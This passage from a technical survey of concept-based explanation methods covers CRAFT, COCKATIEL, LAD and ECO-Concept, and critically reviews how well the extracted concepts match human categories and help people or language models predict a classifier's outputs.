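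Using ordinary least squares instead would drop that constraint and make u a fixed linear function of a. For the excerpt with activations (5, 0, 0), this gives a camerawork coefficient of −0.20 and a derivative of (−0.04, 0.08, 0.31). The resulting map would highlight regions for a concept that isn't present.

Fel and colleagues instead start from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which every solution of the constrained problem satisfies. For one input and a fixed W, they are

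(uWᵀ − a)W = d, with u ≥ 0, d ≥ 0 and uₖdₖ = 0 for every concept k.

The extra number dₖ is the rate at which the error would rise if uₖ increased. If concept k is present, dₖ must be zero, because otherwise a slightly different uₖ would fit better. If the concept is absent, uₖ is zero and dₖ can be positive. For (5, 0, 0), the solution is u = (2, 0) and d = (0, 2).

When the activations change slightly, u and d have to change in such a way that the equations still hold. Write s for u and d together, and F(s, a) = 0 for the equations. Then

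∂F/∂s · Δs + ∂F/∂a · Δa = 0, so Δs = −(∂F/∂s)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂a · Δa.

This technique is known as implicit differentiation. It needs only the solution and not the steps that the algorithm took to find it. In this case the result is simple: absent concepts have a derivative of zero, and the others have the derivative that ordinary least squares would give if they were the only concepts. For (5, 0, 0), that is (0.4, 0.2, 0) for the slow plot and zero for camerawork. (The derivative is undefined when uₖ and dₖ are both zero, where a concept is just about to appear.)

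If z denotes these p numbers, the gradient of the coefficient with respect to the pixels equals the gradient of z·h(x) with z held fixed, so one backward pass through h gives the map. CRAFT's full formula also covers how W would change with A, but we don't need this for a new image because W is already fixed.

Scikit-learn's NMF doesn't return d, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver, which starts from scikit-learn's solution. They passed the gradients to Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that weights an image network's feature maps by their average gradients and sums them. Any other gradient-based heatmap method would work.

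Convolutional networks allow a simpler map, made by fitting the coefficients at each position of the feature maps and colouring the grid by their values. This requires no gradients, but the grid is often only 7 by 7, and the activations at one position also depend on the surrounding parts of the image.

By default, Xplique shows only the part of each map above its 90th percentile. This picks out about a tenth of the map even if the concept is barely present, so the coefficient should appear next to the map.

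Fel and colleagues also generate synthetic images for a concept. They start with an image and change its pixels to maximise

(h(x)·Wₖ) × cosine similarity of h(x) and Wₖ,

minus a penalty for unrealistic images. This favours images that strongly activate the concept's direction and little else. Such an image depends on W but not on which crops happened to be available, so it can help narrow down a name. Suppose that all the top crops show legs in jeans. If the synthetic image shows only a denim texture, the legs are probably not essential.

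### Choosing a name

Jourdan and colleagues named their concepts by hand after looking at the words and clauses with a high φ. They acknowledge that the names depend on who chooses them. For example, two of their names for the negative class, "the worst movie" and "middling movie", differ in how harsh the verdict is, while the third, "boring/stupid movie", describes a fault. Someone else might have put all three on one scale from mild to severe criticism. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label and that this can introduce confirmation bias.

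A good name should let people predict where the concept occurs. Poché and colleagues argue that users can simulate a model if they can predict the concepts from the input and the output from the concepts. One can test a name by giving someone who knows only the name a mix of excerpts with high and low coefficients, none of them used to choose the name, and asking them to pick out the high ones. Agreement between two people on a name is weaker evidence, because both may have overlooked the same thing.

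Several methods leave less to the person doing the naming:

- **The most activating words.** One can run each word of a vocabulary through h separately and list those with the highest coefficients. This is easy to repeat and works well for concepts such as the "attorney" and "lawyer" one in the *ConSim* experiments. It works badly when the meaning lies in the construction: "I wanted to like this film" expresses disappointment without a single negative word.
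- **Labels from a language model.** The model receives the top excerpts and suggests a short description. This is much faster than naming hundreds of concepts by hand, but a language model can find a fluent description for almost any group of texts.
- **Topic models or captions.** Jourdan and colleagues suggest using topic models, which look for themes in collections of texts, to find what the excerpts have in common. For image crops, Fel and colleagues suggest automatic captions. Neither team tested its suggestion.

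Interpreto offers the first two and the plain list of top excerpts. Poché and colleagues recommend interpreting a concept using pieces of text the same size as those it came from. Concepts factorised from whole sentences should therefore be interpreted using sentences, with single words only as a supplement.

When a language model writes the labels, it helps to include excerpts with low coefficients and to mark the words with a high φ. Repeating the request with different samples from the top 10% is an easy check. If the labels differ in substance, the concept is probably a mixture, and reporting only the most elegant label would hide this.

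### Tying concepts to words in advance

Akash and colleagues reverse the usual order in Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the image method they published in July 2026. LAD chooses the names first and then looks for matching directions in the activations:

1. The language model GPT-4o-mini proposes visual phrases of two or three words for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. Filters remove generic phrases and near-duplicates until 25 remain.
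2. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, scores every phrase at each position of a grid on each image. To direct CLIP to one position, LAD draws a small red circle there and compares the image with "a photo of pointy ears".
3. These scores form U, which stays fixed. LAD finds only W, by minimising ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² over all W ≥ 0. Here A has one row for each position in each image.
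4. For a new image, W stays fixed and non-negative least squares gives the coefficients.

Fixing U makes the problem convex, so finding a best W no longer depends on the starting values. The best W is unique if no phrase's scores are a linear combination of the other phrases' scores.

On 500 ImageNet classes and 364 types of scene, LAD scored highest for insertion and FACE for deletion. Higher is better throughout this table:

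| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, scenes | Deletion, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

When Akash and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficients with learned ones, which turns LAD back into ordinary NMF, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language leads the factorisation to directions that matter more to the classifier. But the new coefficients are no longer fixed and no longer come from language, and either change could have lowered the score. Running LAD with phrases for an unrelated class, or with CLIP's scores shuffled between positions, would separate the two effects. If the deletion score stayed at 0.9 with the wrong phrases, the names would not explain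 the high score.

The names are also less reliable than the design suggests, because CLIP plays no part in step 4. The concept "pointy ears" is the direction that best helped rebuild the activations from CLIP's scores for that phrase, and it may respond to something else in a new image. Akash and colleagues found that the concept scores were fairly even before the fitting and much more spread out afterwards. They take this as evidence that the classifier, not CLIP, determines which concepts survive. But the coefficients have also moved away from the CLIP scores that gave the concepts their names, and comparing the two on new images would show how far apart they are. Akash and colleagues do not report testing whether people agree with the names.

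Naming sometimes fails in the LAD paper's own examples. On photographs of skin lesions, LAD's deletion score was only 0.418, though still better than CRAFT's 0.366 and FACE's 0.254. Most of the named concepts lay on the edge of the lesion or the skin around it, rather than on the texture inside, which dermatologists consider most important. On a vision transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded", which isn't a visible property, highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. Results were much better on photographs of the retina, where signs of disease are small and localised, with LAD scoring 0.954 for deletion and FACE 0.863.

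LAD's greatest drawback is that it can find only concepts the language model proposes. The language model seems unlikely to suggest "ski pants" for the class "shovel", and one of the filters favours phrases that match the class's average image, making unusual concepts even less likely. LAD therefore shares some of TCAV's original weakness, although the user no longer has to collect examples. It looks most useful for finding where a classifier uses features that people already expect. For unexpected features, it is safer to run NMF first and name the concepts afterwards.

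LAD fits a class in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for CRAFT, but the phrases and CLIP scores take about another 21 seconds the first time, so speed is not a reason to prefer either method.

### Splitting a concept that nobody can name

If the top crops of a concept seem to have nothing in common, CRAFT splits it:

1. Take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the concept.
2. Run them through the network again, but only up to an earlier layer, where distinct patterns may not yet have merged.
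3. Factorise these activations into a few sub-concepts.
4. Look at the top crops for each sub-concept, and repeat the procedure at a still earlier layer if necessary.

With 5,000 crops, 500 are left for the first split and 50 for a second, so the procedure soon runs out of data. Fel and colleagues point out that extracting concepts for a class already follows the same pattern, because it takes images that the network groups together at its output and splits them at an earlier layer. Their example of splitting a concept further uses the class "parachute". In their tests, people usually thought a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the original concept.

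A sub-concept that is easy to name may still be irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose an earlier layer separates red parachutes from blue ones, but later layers merge them because colour doesn't help identify a parachute. Each sub-concept therefore needs its own importance score, computed from the earlier layer with Integrated Gradients or Sobol indices.

Fel and colleagues' basic example for craft-xai doesn't include this procedure, but it returns the crops and their coefficients. A user can therefore select the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients, compute their activations at an earlier layer and factorise those activations with any NMF program. COCKATIEL has no such step, and splitting a text concept would usually call for Semi-NMF, because RoBERTa's earlier layers produce both positive and negative activations.

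Some concepts will still be unclear after splitting, and these can keep their numbers. Showing "concept 7" with its importance and a random sample of its top excerpts is more honest than inventing a label, and it lets a reader who knows the subject better try to interpret it.

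## Testing whether the concepts match human ones

When one person names a concept, other people may not recognise it. Jourdan and colleagues tested COCKATIEL's concepts against passages that people had marked in beer reviews. Fel and colleagues showed participants sets of image crops from CRAFT and asked them to find the crop that didn't belong in each set.

### The beer reviews

The beer reviews come from a public dataset in which drinkers describe a beer and give it marks from 0 to 5 for appearance, aroma, palate (how it feels in the mouth), taste and overall quality. Jourdan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier to predict whether the overall mark exceeds 3, without giving it the other four marks.

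In 994 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. Jourdan and colleagues checked how well each of COCKATIEL's concepts predicted the location of these passages, and for each aspect they kept the concept with the highest F1. This score combines two others:

- **Precision** is the share of the words picked out by the concept that the annotators also marked.
- **Recall** is the share of the annotators' words that the concept picks out.
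- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the annotators marked 20 words about aroma, and a concept picks out 30 words, 12 of them among those 20. Precision is 40%, recall is 60% and F1 is 48%. A concept that picked out every word of a 184-word review, the average length in this dataset, would have a recall of 100% but an F1 of only 20%.

The main comparison is with ConRAT, the rationale model that selects several snippets per review. It also learned only from the overall mark. All figures are percentages:

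| | COCKATIEL, l = 20 | ConRAT, l = 20 | COCKATIEL, l = 10 | ConRAT, l = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, appearance | 69.4 | 55.3 | 59.7 | 34.8 |
| F1, aroma | 37.7 | 33.6 | 38.9 | 22.7 |
| F1, palate | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 17.3 |
| F1, taste | 48.4 | 42.4 | 50.9 | 20.3 |
| Average F1 | 47.0 | 40.9 | 45.5 | 23.8 |
| Average precision | 40.6 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| Average recall | 58.4 | 39.7 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
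| Accuracy of the classifier | 95.2 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 91.3 |

With l = 20, COCKATIEL's average precision is lower than ConRAT's, although Jourdan and colleagues write that COCKATIEL beats the other methods on precision, recall and F1.

### What l stands for

The large gap at l = 10 is mostly an artefact, because l is the number of concepts for COCKATIEL but the length of each snippet in words for Antognini and Faltings. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022), which presents the same experiment, also uses l for snippet length. ConRAT started with ten concepts in both cases. Antognini and Faltings kept the five that overlapped least and matched them to the aspects by hand.

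One can estimate from ConRAT's scores how much a short snippet costs. Precision divided by recall equals the number of words the annotators marked divided by the number the method picked out. For taste, the 20-word snippets have a precision of 56.5% and a recall of 33.9%, which implies that the annotators marked about 33 words per review. The 10-word snippets imply about 35. A 10-word snippet can therefore cover at most 30% or so of the passage on taste, which limits F1 to about 45% even if every word is right. COCKATIEL's 50.9% was out of reach whatever ConRAT selected. (This assumes that both teams counted words in the same way and that nearly every snippet had its full length.)

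The comparison at l = 20 is fairer, and its result varies by aspect. For appearance, COCKATIEL picks out about as many words as ConRAT but has higher precision (67.5% against 57.8%) and recall (71.4% against 53.0%). Its lead is smaller on aroma and almost zero on palate. For taste, it seems to pick out about 70 words per review. That gives it a recall of 73.3%, more than twice ConRAT's, but only 36.1% of those words are about taste, against 56.5% for ConRAT. Which method is better for taste depends on whether a user would rather miss part of a passage or read irrelevant text.

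COCKATIEL's excerpts also suit this test because they are whole sentences, as are the passages the annotators marked. ConRAT's fixed-length snippets often start or stop mid-sentence.

### How much the F1 scores prove

Jourdan and colleagues used the same 994 reviews to choose the concepts and to score them. This inflates the scores, though probably not by much, since chance can add little when there are only 20 candidates and almost a thousand reviews. The choice matters more for interpreting the result, which shows that, for each aspect, some concept among the 20 overlaps with it to some degree. A user without annotated reviews wouldn't know which concept that was, and the procedure allows one concept to be matched to two aspects. ConRAT had only five candidates, but its developers also needed to know the aspects to match concepts to them.

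Choosing the concepts on half of the reviews and scoring them on the other half would remove the inflation. Repeating the search with random rows of A, as in the control for deletion, would show how high the best of 20 arbitrary directions can score.

ConRAT also uses a different classifier, a recurrent network with fixed word vectors, while COCKATIEL was applied to RoBERTa, which had already learned from a vast amount of general text. COCKATIEL's concepts may therefore match the aspects better because RoBERTa represents language better, rather than because COCKATIEL is better at finding concepts. Running COCKATIEL on a recurrent network like ConRAT's would separate the two explanations.

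Even the accuracies aren't directly comparable. Antognini and Faltings counted overall marks below 2 as negative and marks of 3 or more as positive, and sampled equal numbers of each. Leaving out the reviews in between should make the task easier, but the mix of classes also matters. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, trained a RoBERTa classifier on beer reviews with the same cut-off as Jourdan and colleagues, but it reached only 88.2%. This is seven points below COCKATIEL's RoBERTa classifier, which suggests that the choice of reviews or the training can change accuracy by at least as much as the four-point difference between COCKATIEL's classifier and ConRAT.

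A more basic doubt is whether the test measures anything about the trained classifier. Many beer reviewers go through the aspects in order, and some write headings. One review that Antognini and Faltings reproduce has separate parts for appearance, smell, taste and mouthfeel. Almost any good representation of text would place sentences about foam close together and sentences about hops apart from them. One could check this by factorising RoBERTa's activations before it is trained on beer ratings. If the F1 scores were just as high, the concepts would reflect how people write about beer, and the classifier's training would have contributed nothing to the match.

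Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure how much the concepts affect the model's predictions. Once the concepts have been found, F1 depends only on h and W, so replacing the classifier head's weights with random numbers would not change the scores. Reporting each chosen concept's contribution to the class score would take little extra work, because the head is linear. Appearance has by far the highest F1, but a drinker can admire a beer's colour and still dislike the beer, so the classifier may give that concept very little weight.

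### Finding the intruder

Few datasets come with annotated passages, and even when annotations exist, a concept can make sense to people without matching any of the annotated categories. Asking people directly avoids both problems. Antognini and Faltings showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk single snippets without the rest of the review, and asked them to guess both the aspect and whether the opinion was positive. With five aspects and two opinions, a random guess would be right 10% of the time. Of the five methods tested, workers guessed correctly most often with ConRAT's snippets. However, workers still need a list of aspects to choose from.

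In the intruder test, which needs no list, Fel and colleagues showed participants five image crops, four from one CRAFT concept and one from a different concept of the same class. If the concept is coherent, the odd crop should be easy to spot. Taking the intruder from the same class makes the test harder, since a picture of a fish among pictures of chainsaws would stand out even if the concept were incoherent.

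Each of the 73 volunteers answered 15 questions about concepts and 15 about sub-concepts, which CRAFT obtains by splitting a concept at an earlier layer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| | Machine-learning experts (36) | Lay people (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.8% (p = 0.18) | 67.0% (p = 0.043) |
| Preferred the sub-concept in a direct choice | 76.1% | 75.0% |

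Both groups did far better than chance, so people can see what most of these crops have in common. The evidence that splitting helps is weaker. With splitting, the experts gave 25 more correct answers out of 540, which could easily be luck. The lay people gave 33 more out of 555, with a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Since both groups improved by a similar amount, splitting probably helps a little. The experts came from the researchers' own laboratory and company, so their results may not carry over to other specialists.

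The last row comes from a separate experiment. Participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which one suited it better. About three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept, with p < 0.001 in both groups of participants. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a narrower group will usually contain closer matches. If parachute pictures were split by sky colour, people would probably also put a grey-sky crop with the other grey skies. Comparing CRAFT's sub-concepts with equally small groups that share only their colours would better test whether the split is meaningful.

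The intruder test can also mislead in either direction. If NMF has split one pattern between two concepts, the intruder may look like the other crops, and people will fail to spot it even though the pattern is clear. A concept can also pass because its crops are only superficially alike, so even the colour-based concepts that CRAFT found in an untrained network would probably do well.

### COCKATIEL's concepts against three rivals

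In 2025, Sun and colleagues ran an intruder test on text to compare COCKATIEL with their own method, ECO-Concept, and two others, Concept-SHAP and ProtoTEx. Concept-SHAP explains an existing classifier, as COCKATIEL does, while ProtoTEx trains a new one that compares each text with learned prototypes.

ECO-Concept also trains a new classifier. Its class scores depend only on how strongly the words of a text activate each of 20 concepts. During training, the language model GPT-4o summarises each concept from its top examples, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the summary to highlight words in other texts. To favour concepts that a language model can describe, training adds a penalty that grows as these highlights differ more from the words that activate the concept. Important concepts count for more in this penalty.

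Participants saw four texts with highlighted words and had to find the one that didn't fit the concept, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Texts | COCKATIEL | Concept-SHAP | ProtoTEx | ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 66.7 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 76.7 |
| Beer reviews | 63.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 66.7 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 76.7 |
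| Film reviews (IMDB) | 83.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 90.0 |
| News articles | 76.7 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Real and fake news on Twitter | 85.0 | 85.0 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| Citations in scientific papers | 68.3 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 70.0 |
| Average | 72.9 | 58.8 | 57.1 | 80.7 |

The figure for each dataset is based on 60 answers, because three people judged each of 20 concepts. ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL is therefore one answer on the Twitter texts and one on the citations. Over all seven datasets, ECO-Concept has 339 correct answers and COCKATIEL has 306, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. COCKATIEL came second or tied for second on every dataset.

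This test is better evidence about COCKATIEL than the beer experiment because other researchers ran it, nobody picked the best concepts in advance, and the comparison with Concept-SHAP used the same kind of RoBERTa classifier. It also qualifies the beer result, since COCKATIEL's concepts for beer were the hardest of the seven sets to recognise, although some match the annotated aspects fairly well.

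Sun and colleagues also used a language model to judge which concepts had a clear meaning. It classed 55% of COCKATIEL's concepts as clear on beer reviews and 35% on film reviews, compared with 85% and 65% for ECO-Concept. These scores favour ECO-Concept, which had learned from similar judgements. They also differ from the human results. People found the intruder in 83.3% of the film questions, although the language model classed only 7 of COCKATIEL's 20 film concepts as clear.

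One possible reason is that the language model had to find a single relation between all the highlighted passages and state it in at most ten words, which is harder than noticing that one of four texts doesn't fit. Another is that the intruder may sometimes have come from a concept for the opposite class, and a positive review among negative ones would be easy to spot. Taking intruders only from the same class, as Fel and colleagues did, would rule this out.

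ECO-Concept's lead matters most to someone who is free to choose a new classifier. It was about as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets, so its clearer concepts came with little or no loss of accuracy. But, like a rationale model, it explains only its own predictions. Its highlighted words also call for some caution, because the encoder mixes information from the whole text into the representation of every word. The word "creamy" may activate a concept partly because of something elsewhere in the review. The penalty makes the highlights look sensible, but it doesn't account for where the information came from.

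### When people and classifiers use different concepts

An explanation can match human ideas or be faithful to the classifier without doing both. People judge a concept by its examples, while the classifier's output depends on the weights its head gives the concept. Training also doesn't favour human categories over other features that predict the label equally well.

The experiments with ConRAT show that a model can become more accurate while its concepts agree less with human ones. With five concepts and 10-word snippets, ConRAT was 89.6% accurate and its average F1 over five aspects (the four above and the overall impression) was 26.9%. Without the penalty for overlapping snippets, accuracy rose to 91.1% while F1 fell to 18.4%. Antognini and Faltings attribute the higher accuracy to spurious correlations. If they are right, the version that people would find less sensible had more ways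 to predict the label.

They found something similar in Amazon reviews of electronics, where they took the text after "pros:" and "cons:" as the human explanation. RNP and a version of ConRAT with one concept were both 75.5% accurate, but their F1 scores for matching the human explanation were 23.8% and 41.3%. Both models predict only from the text they select, so that text is the basis of RNP's predictions despite its low score. RNP apparently predicted the ratings from passages that people wouldn't have chosen. A low match with human concepts can therefore accurately reflect how a classifier works, and a method that always produced sensible concepts would hide this.

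*FACE* gives an example from images, a ResNet-34 trained to sort celebrity portraits into black hair, blond hair, gray hair and people wearing a hat. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept shows hair, ICE's shows the forehead and FACE's shows facial features. Grey-haired people tend to be older, so wrinkles could help the network nearly as much as the hair itself. If it relies on them, CRAFT's concept would give users the wrong idea of how the network will classify a young person with grey hair, even though most people would call that concept the right one and it would do well in an intruder test.

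FACE's developers conclude that the network relies on facial features. For these portraits, the class probabilities from FACE's reconstructions have an average KL divergence of 0.021 from the original ones, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT and 0.212 for ICE. This closer match makes FACE's account more credible, but it doesn't show that FACE's concepts are the right ones, and the deletion scores for these portraits are also inconclusive.

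Editing the photographs would be a more direct test. One could change only the hair, from grey to brown, in one copy of each photograph and smooth only the wrinkles in another, then run the whole network on both copies. If the score for "gray hair" falls much more when the wrinkles disappear than when the hair changes colour, FACE is right about this network, even if its concept looks odd to people.

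## Testing whether explanations help predict the classifier

People may easily recognise a concept without learning anything from it about the classifier. Simulatability tests measure how much explanations help someone predict the classifier's outputs on new inputs. Jourdan and colleagues left these tests for future work.

Hong and Roth distinguish two versions of the test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the classifier's output for a changed version of that input, such as a film review with the complaint about the plot removed. The studies of CRAFT and of text concepts all use forward simulation.

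Simulatability depends on both the explanation and its audience. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth describe it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. A list of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict an output. A simple but wrong explanation would also fail, because people would confidently predict the wrong outputs.

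### A test with people

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, developed a forward-simulation test for image classifiers and used it to compare six heatmap methods. Each of their 1,150 participants went through three rounds with two steps each:

1. Look at five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, an explanation of each prediction.
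2. Predict the classifier's output for seven new images, without explanations.

A method's utility is the accuracy of people who trained with its explanations, divided by the accuracy of those who saw only images and predictions. A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

The new images come without explanations because an explanation can reveal the classifier's output. If a method coloured its heatmaps red for one class and blue for the other, people could predict every output without learning anything about the classifier. A control group saw heatmaps computed without the classifier, to account for the possibility that any extra picture makes people pay more attention.

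There were three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves, but relies on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier assigns leaves to two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape. In the third, ResNet50 has to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confuses. For the first and third tasks, Colin and colleagues chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means that someone who always names the right animal predicts the classifier's answer only 50% of the time.

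### The results for CRAFT

Fel and colleagues repeated the test with CRAFT and ACE, using between 22 and 32 participants per method and task. One group saw CRAFT's concepts without the maps that locate them in each image. This table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, with the utility in brackets:

| Explanations during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
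| Heatmaps unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

The husky result is impressive. If the classifier was wrong on half of the test images, an accuracy of 94.5% means participants predicted at least 89% of its mistakes, which they can't have done by recognising the animals. The maps also seem to matter, since the concepts alone were only slightly more useful than Grad-CAM.

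The comparison uses scores that Colin and colleagues had already published for the heatmap methods and for the group without explanations, so the CRAFT participants were recruited later. If they were more attentive than the earlier participants, the comparison overstates CRAFT's utility. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the ACE group was also new and did much worse than the CRAFT group on the same task.

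On the leaves, CRAFT's lead over SmoothGrad is about seven correct answers out of 672, which could easily be due to chance. Accuracy with either method was about ten percentage points higher than with no explanation.

No method helped with the foxes, though Saliency, another heatmap method, came closest, with a utility of 1.00. CRAFT users were right 52% of the time, which is close to guessing and about eight points worse than people without explanations. Colin and colleagues had investigated why heatmaps fail on this task and found that the highlighted regions looked very similar for the two classes, although the heatmaps were no less faithful and no more complicated than on the other tasks. They concluded that knowing where to look doesn't help people who can't see what the difference is. CRAFT is supposed to show the difference, but it failed too. Perhaps crops of two similar foxes are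 still too hard for lay people to tell apart, or the classifier's mistakes follow no rule that people can learn from 15 images. The explanations may also have drawn attention to the animals' real features, so that people tried to identify the fox instead of predicting the classifier's output.

Colin and colleagues also compared utility with deletion scores and found that, on the dogs and leaves, some of the heatmap methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. The comparison covered only six methods, all of them heatmaps, so it is weak evidence about concepts, but it is a good reason not to substitute a steep deletion curve for a user study.

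CRAFT's study therefore supports the fairly specific claim that NMF concepts, together with maps, can help people learn a simple rule that the classifier follows instead of the correct one.

### When concepts misled people

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports a much worse result with concepts adapted from ICE. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and the shape of the body's blocks partly predictive of the class, and trained a classifier on the pictures. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

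People who saw the concepts were right only 32% of the time, while those who saw 50 pictures sorted by class score, with no other explanation, were right 81% of the time. The concepts misled most of their users, about 81% of whom thought the background was relevant, although the classifier hardly used it.

This doesn't directly contradict CRAFT's results. The classifier's activations included negative values, so Sixt and colleagues used a factorisation without the non-negativity constraint. They also took the activations from the middle of the network, and the five concepts they showed correlated only weakly with the class score (0.21 to 0.34). The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so it was impossible to tell whether its colour, shape or posture mattered. CRAFT's concepts could have the same difficulty when several properties appear in the same part of an image.

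The sorted pictures would also be a stronger baseline for CRAFT than 15 unsorted images. On the husky task, a grid sorted by class score might reveal the snow without factorisation. Nobody has yet compared such a grid with CRAFT on that task.

### Replacing people with language models

Comparing many methods, classifiers and datasets would take thousands of participants. *ConSim* (Poché and colleagues, January 2025) therefore used language models as simulators, which predict the classifier's outputs in place of people. The main experiments covered 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini and cost about $7.

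A full experiment has three phases:

1. **Initial phase:** the simulator reads a description of the task and the most important concepts for each class.
2. **Learning phase:** it sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, and in some versions also the concepts behind each prediction.
3. **Evaluation phase:** it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts without explanations.

Simpler versions leave out the learning phase, the concepts or both. The prompt describes each concept by the words that activate it most and gives its importance as one of four signs from "−−" to "++". The classifier is right on half of the 40 texts.

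The four datasets contained short biographies from ten professions, film reviews from IMDB, film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and tweets labelled by emotion. The five classifiers were DistilBERT, T5, Llama-3-8B, and versions of DistilBERT and T5 with an added ReLU. Poché and colleagues tried between 3 and 500 concepts. The best number was often very high, but the prompts showed only the important concepts.

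Scores from different datasets or classifiers aren't comparable, so the researchers ranked the methods by Copeland's method, a voting system. For each pair of methods, it counts how often each scores higher in otherwise identical settings, with a tie as half a win. If NMF beats PCA in six settings out of ten, ties in two and loses in two, its win rate against PCA is 70%. A method's final rank depends on how many other methods it beats or ties with overall.

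These are the ranks overall and for the two classifiers on which NMF could run:

| Method | All settings | DistilBERT with ReLU | T5 with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ICA | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Single neurons | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| SVD | 7 | 7 | 7 |

NMF also ranked first when two Gemini models acted as simulators on a subset of the settings. But its rank comes only from the two classifiers with an added ReLU, where single neurons did about as well. Single neurons ranked only third or fourth on the three unmodified classifiers, so the added ReLU may have made the neurons easier to understand. *ConSim* therefore supports choosing NMF over PCA and SVD more strongly than it supports factorising the activations at all.

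A more serious problem is that explanations made no detectable difference when the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, could see the class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts. They had anticipated this and repeated the experiments with anonymous classes, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. Explanations then clearly helped, and the differences between methods came mainly from these experiments.

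There is also no proof, as Poché and colleagues acknowledge, that people would rank the methods in the same way. *ConSim* relies on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated a user study with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, though some agreed with people more than others did. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this was a single study in one domain, and that it didn't test whether language models rank several explanation methods as people do.

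### Simulators that solve the task themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, confirms the suspicion about visible class names. Poché and colleagues repeated the *ConSim* experiments with Semi-NMF instead of NMF, Qwen-3.5-9B as a different simulator, and 50 random selections of texts instead of five. The two teams overlap (Fanny Jourdan, who led the work on COCKATIEL, belongs to both), so this is not an independent replication, but it is quite critical of the original method.

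The ranking was broadly the same. Sparse autoencoders came first this time, followed by ICA and Semi-NMF, and all three did better than no explanation. PCA and SVD were again near the bottom.

With visible class names, however, simulators often scored above 0.7 when they saw only the task description and the names, without any examples or explanations. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score about 0.5, because the classifier is wrong on half of the texts. To reach 0.7, it must also match 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

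0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

It can do this without knowing anything about the classifier if some of the texts are misleading or ambiguous enough that both make the same mistake.

The IMDB film reviews show the problem most clearly. Without examples, every simulator agreed with the correct sentiment labels more than 90% of the time. But across all versions of the prompt, the simulators agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, which is no better than chance.

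Adding concepts changed the scores little. For Qwen and two other simulators, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, concepts usually raised the score by one to three percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest simulator, explanations tended to lower it. Word-level attributions and explanations written by a language model did no better than concepts, which suggests that the problem lies at least partly in the test. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate another classifier, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered the scores.

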